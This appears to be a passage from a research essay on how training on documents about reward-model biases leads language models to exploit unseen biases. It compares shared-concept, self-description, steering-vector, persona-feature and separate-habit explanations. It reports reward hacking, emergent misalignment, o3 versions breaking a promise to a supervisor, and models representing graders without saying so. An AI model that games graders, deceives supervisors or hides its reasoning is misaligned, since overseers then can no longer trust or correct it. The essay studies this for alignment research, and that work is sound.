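The wording of the documents could help to distinguish the two explanations. Kutasov and colleagues tried some documents framed as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, which resembles the facts about reward models, and others framed as what Claude tends to be like, which resembles the facts about chatbots. Every kind of document worked better for factual recall than the same information in chat format. Comparing how much each framing changes behaviour would be more informative.

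Their models also did not fully identify with the description. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A description of chatbots in general might be even harder for a model to apply to itself, unless later training shows that the description fits.

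*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* relies on self-description more directly. Its documents state facts about a model's own outputs to make the model produce a particular marker. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, documents failed to change how a model generalised from later training. Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward-hack.

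*Shallow Beliefs* used a document tag and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, both of which can make implanted facts less prominent. But the Haiku documents also had a tag and still influenced how the model generalised. One possible reason for the difference is that the Haiku documents listed specific behaviours to adopt, whereas those in *Shallow Beliefs* offered a new interpretation of one behaviour.

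### A constant push in one direction

Fine-tuning changes millions of numbers or more, but its effect on a model's activations can be simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that it often does little more than add a fixed vector $v$, called a steering vector, to the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + v$$

In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the cautious option in varied scenarios that never labelled either option as risky or safe. Afterwards, it could identify itself as cautious. The researchers had trained a low-rank adapter on a single layer, so they could measure exactly what the adapter added to the activations. It added nearly the same direction to 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words this direction promoted included "cautious"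 and "lowering".

Wang and colleagues then trained single vectors from scratch, without an adapter. On every task except one about hidden triggers, the vectors produced out-of-context reasoning at least as well as the adapters did. They suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes, and that training finds a direction that activates the concept, so all of those uses change together.

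Reinforcement learning can work in a similar way. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained on mathematics problems improved accuracy about as much as full training for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Low-rank adapters usually made up the remaining difference.

A constant push could explain why the Haiku model adds rhymes to poems and compliments to Chinese answers, because later layers can respond to the push in combination with the topic, as the circuits illustrate. In a direct example, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make a model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Although they added the vector whether or not the trigger was present, the model learned the distinction almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. It did not generalise further, and neither did the model with an adapter, which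 could not reliably report that it had a trigger.

In the tasks about unnamed cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, such as "City 50337". Repeated training runs for the same function produced quite different vectors, so a vector that reproduces a behaviour may not match the one that ordinary training would add.

For the Haiku model, this explanation predicts that adding a single vector to the mid-trained model would make all five test biases more common. The same vector should have much less effect on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on documents about the biases. Researchers could run a similar test on Llama by adding the average difference between the mid-trained model and the model after preference training to the mid-trained model. Minder and colleagues similarly used average differences to reveal traces of narrow training.

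If training had merely pushed the model towards odd additions in general, the test biases should also have increased in the experiment without the documents, but they hardly did. The push must therefore have worked through something the model learned from the documents, such as a concept of reward-model biases or a description of chatbots that exploit them.

### Persona features and broad changes after narrow training

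Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. Researchers have found features that push a model towards this broader misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

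OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o to find features whose activity had changed after retraining. One became much more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "misaligned persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduced such replies. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 120 examples of secure code brought measured misalignment back to 0%.

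The researchers propose asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" to predict how a model will generalise. This combines self-description with a constant push, because training strengthens one direction that represents a kind of character. The model had learned about such characters from ordinary text, whereas the Haiku model had to learn about score-seeking chatbots from the synthetic documents.

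A feature that changes a lot during training doesn't necessarily cause the new behaviour, however. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each feature's contribution to a particular reply:

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the current activation and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The loss is lower when the reply is more likely, and the gradient $g$ measures how the loss responds to small changes in the activation. A feature scores highly only if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the reply more likely. If $g \cdot d = -0.2$ and $(a-\bar{a}) \cdot d = 3$, then $\delta = 0.6$, so returning the feature to its average level should increase the loss by about 0.6.

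The researchers compared good and bad replies to the same prompts from two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both models, the same feature showed the largest difference in estimated contribution between good and bad replies. It responds to provocative political writing, and steering with it increased misaligned replies by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. Features selected by their difference in estimated contribution were more likely to steer the behaviour than features selected by how much their activity had changed.

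Sheshadri and colleagues selected feature 30277 in the Llama replication by its activity, and this method would be a better test of it. Researchers could compare poems with and without the extra rhyme, then Chinese answers with and without a compliment. If a shared concept or a constant push explains both behaviours, some of the same features should contribute to both. If the behaviours are separate habits, the most important features should mostly differ.

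### Separate habits

The model could learn each habit separately, without a common cause. It could learn to add chocolate because training rewarded chocolate, and to add rhymes because it encountered a few poems with extra rhymes. The documents would help by making the behaviours familiar, as Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of Pangolin helped a model discover a reward for writing in German. A test bias should then increase only if training includes examples of it or accidentally rewards it, and the biases that got past the filter most often should increase most.

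Several results fit this explanation, including the direct path from cooking to chocolate, the weaker train biases in the model trained without the documents, and the very small effect of new reward-model preferences on the Llama model.

But other results are harder to explain this way. Suppressing one group of features reduced extra rhymes, emergency advice and voting reminders, which suggests that these behaviours are not fully separate. The test biases also increased in the run without supervised fine-tuning, although accidental rewards could have contributed. Experiments such as Mehri and Schütze's also show that models can extend a pattern to items they have seen no examples of.

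Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant gave advice. These reduced misbehaviour as much as the best demonstrations did, with 1/28 as much data. If the model had learned only separate habits, the demonstrations that most resembled the tests should have helped most.

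The Llama replication allows a more direct test, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained a separate adapter at each stage. Researchers could remove the adapter trained on the documents about biases and keep the one trained to exploit them. If the second adapter stores the extra rhyme as a habit, the model should still add it. If the model relies on a description stored in the first adapter, the rhyme should mostly disappear, though well-practised behaviours such as adding chocolate might survive. The second adapter was trained with the first in place, so removing the first could also disrupt the model in other ways.

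*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a method that could refine this test by transplanting selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original. The paper found that models retrieve newly learned facts in two ways, by adding the information while processing the relevant name or by recalling it just before writing the answer. Some facts required both, while for others either was enough. The method could show whether the model giving the biased replies retrieves the information about rhymes when it reads the word "poem" or only when it is about to continue past the end of the poem.

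### Opposite beliefs about what graders reward

To test whether beliefs about reward models drive a behaviour, researchers would ideally change those beliefs and nothing else. Højmark and colleagues came close to this with their two-copy experiment on OpenAI models. In one copy, documents state that a grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers matched the amount of text about each party, then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions:

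$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

A simple model shows why this isolates belief better than the Haiku experiment does. Let $h$ be the rate that both copies would share because of old habits and because the documents draw attention to list-building. Let $g$ be the influence of the grader's preference and $u$ the influence of the users' preference. If these effects add up, the two rates are $h+g-u$ and $h-g+u$, and

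$$\text{gap} = (h+g-u) - (h-g+u) = 2(g-u)$$

The shared part, $h$, cancels when one copy's rate is subtracted from the other's. With $h = 50\%$, $g = 30\%$ and $u = 10\%$, the copies would write comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. A model that follows the grader only because it assumes that users agree would have no reason to follow it here, because the documents state that users want the opposite. The Haiku experiment compared a model with documents to one without, so the documents could have changed the model's familiarity with the behaviours as well as its beliefs.

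Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. The method worked less well on the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model.

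They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

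Training on reward hacking increased the effect too. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

These documents did not describe how AI models respond to graders, so a model could not produce the result by copying a description of itself. Separate habits or a constant push also do not easily explain why two copies of the same model would behave in opposite ways, unless the documents changed their effects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that beliefs about a grader can guide behaviour, but it does not establish whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

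Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from a released model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that the model increasingly represented graders during training, sometimes without mentioning them in its reasoning. Steering against that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

The Haiku model could still work differently. The o3 versions reason in words before acting and had much more reinforcement learning, while the Haiku model answers immediately and learned to exploit biases in a short, artificial training process. Researchers could apply the same design by training one copy of the Haiku model on documents in which reward models favour extra rhymes and another on documents in which reward models penalise them. Neither set would mention how chatbots respond. Both copies would then receive the same training on the 47 train biases. If a shared concept guides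 the behaviour, extra rhymes should become more common in the first copy's responses than in the second's.

### Observations that separate the explanations

The table lists what the simplest form of each explanation predicts. Its predictions for a constant push assume that the push activates something the model learned from the documents.

| Observation | Shared concept | Self-description | Constant push | Separate habits | Result so far |
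|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later training without the documents | Little rise in test biases | Little rise | Little rise | Little rise, and weaker train biases | Test biases rose from 17% to 20%; train biases were also weaker |
| A new reward-model preference in the prompt | Model follows it | Model follows it if it sees itself as a score-seeker | Depends on what the push represents | Model ignores it | Haiku favoured reward models somewhat; Llama hardly did |
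| Suppressing RM-bias features | Many biases become rarer | Same, if the features represent such chatbots | Same, if the features carry the push | Little effect on practised habits | Biases became rarer in three traced replies |
| Documents that never mention chatbots' behaviour | Test biases still rise | No rise | Test biases still rise | Rise only with stray examples or rewards | Untested in Haiku; late o3 versions followed the grader |
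| Two copies with opposite beliefs about reward models | Copies behave in opposite ways | No difference if chatbots go unmentioned | No difference, unless beliefs change the push's effect | Little difference | Untested in Haiku; large difference in late o3 |
| One fixed vector added after mid-training | Test biases may rise | Test biases may rise | All test biases rise | Little effect on test biases | Untested |
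| Removing the documents' adapter from Llama | Test biases mostly disappear | Test biases mostly disappear | Test biases mostly disappear | Learned test biases remain | Untested |
| No examples or rewards for test biases at any later stage | Test biases still rise | Test biases still rise | Test biases still rise | No rise | Untested with both sources removed |
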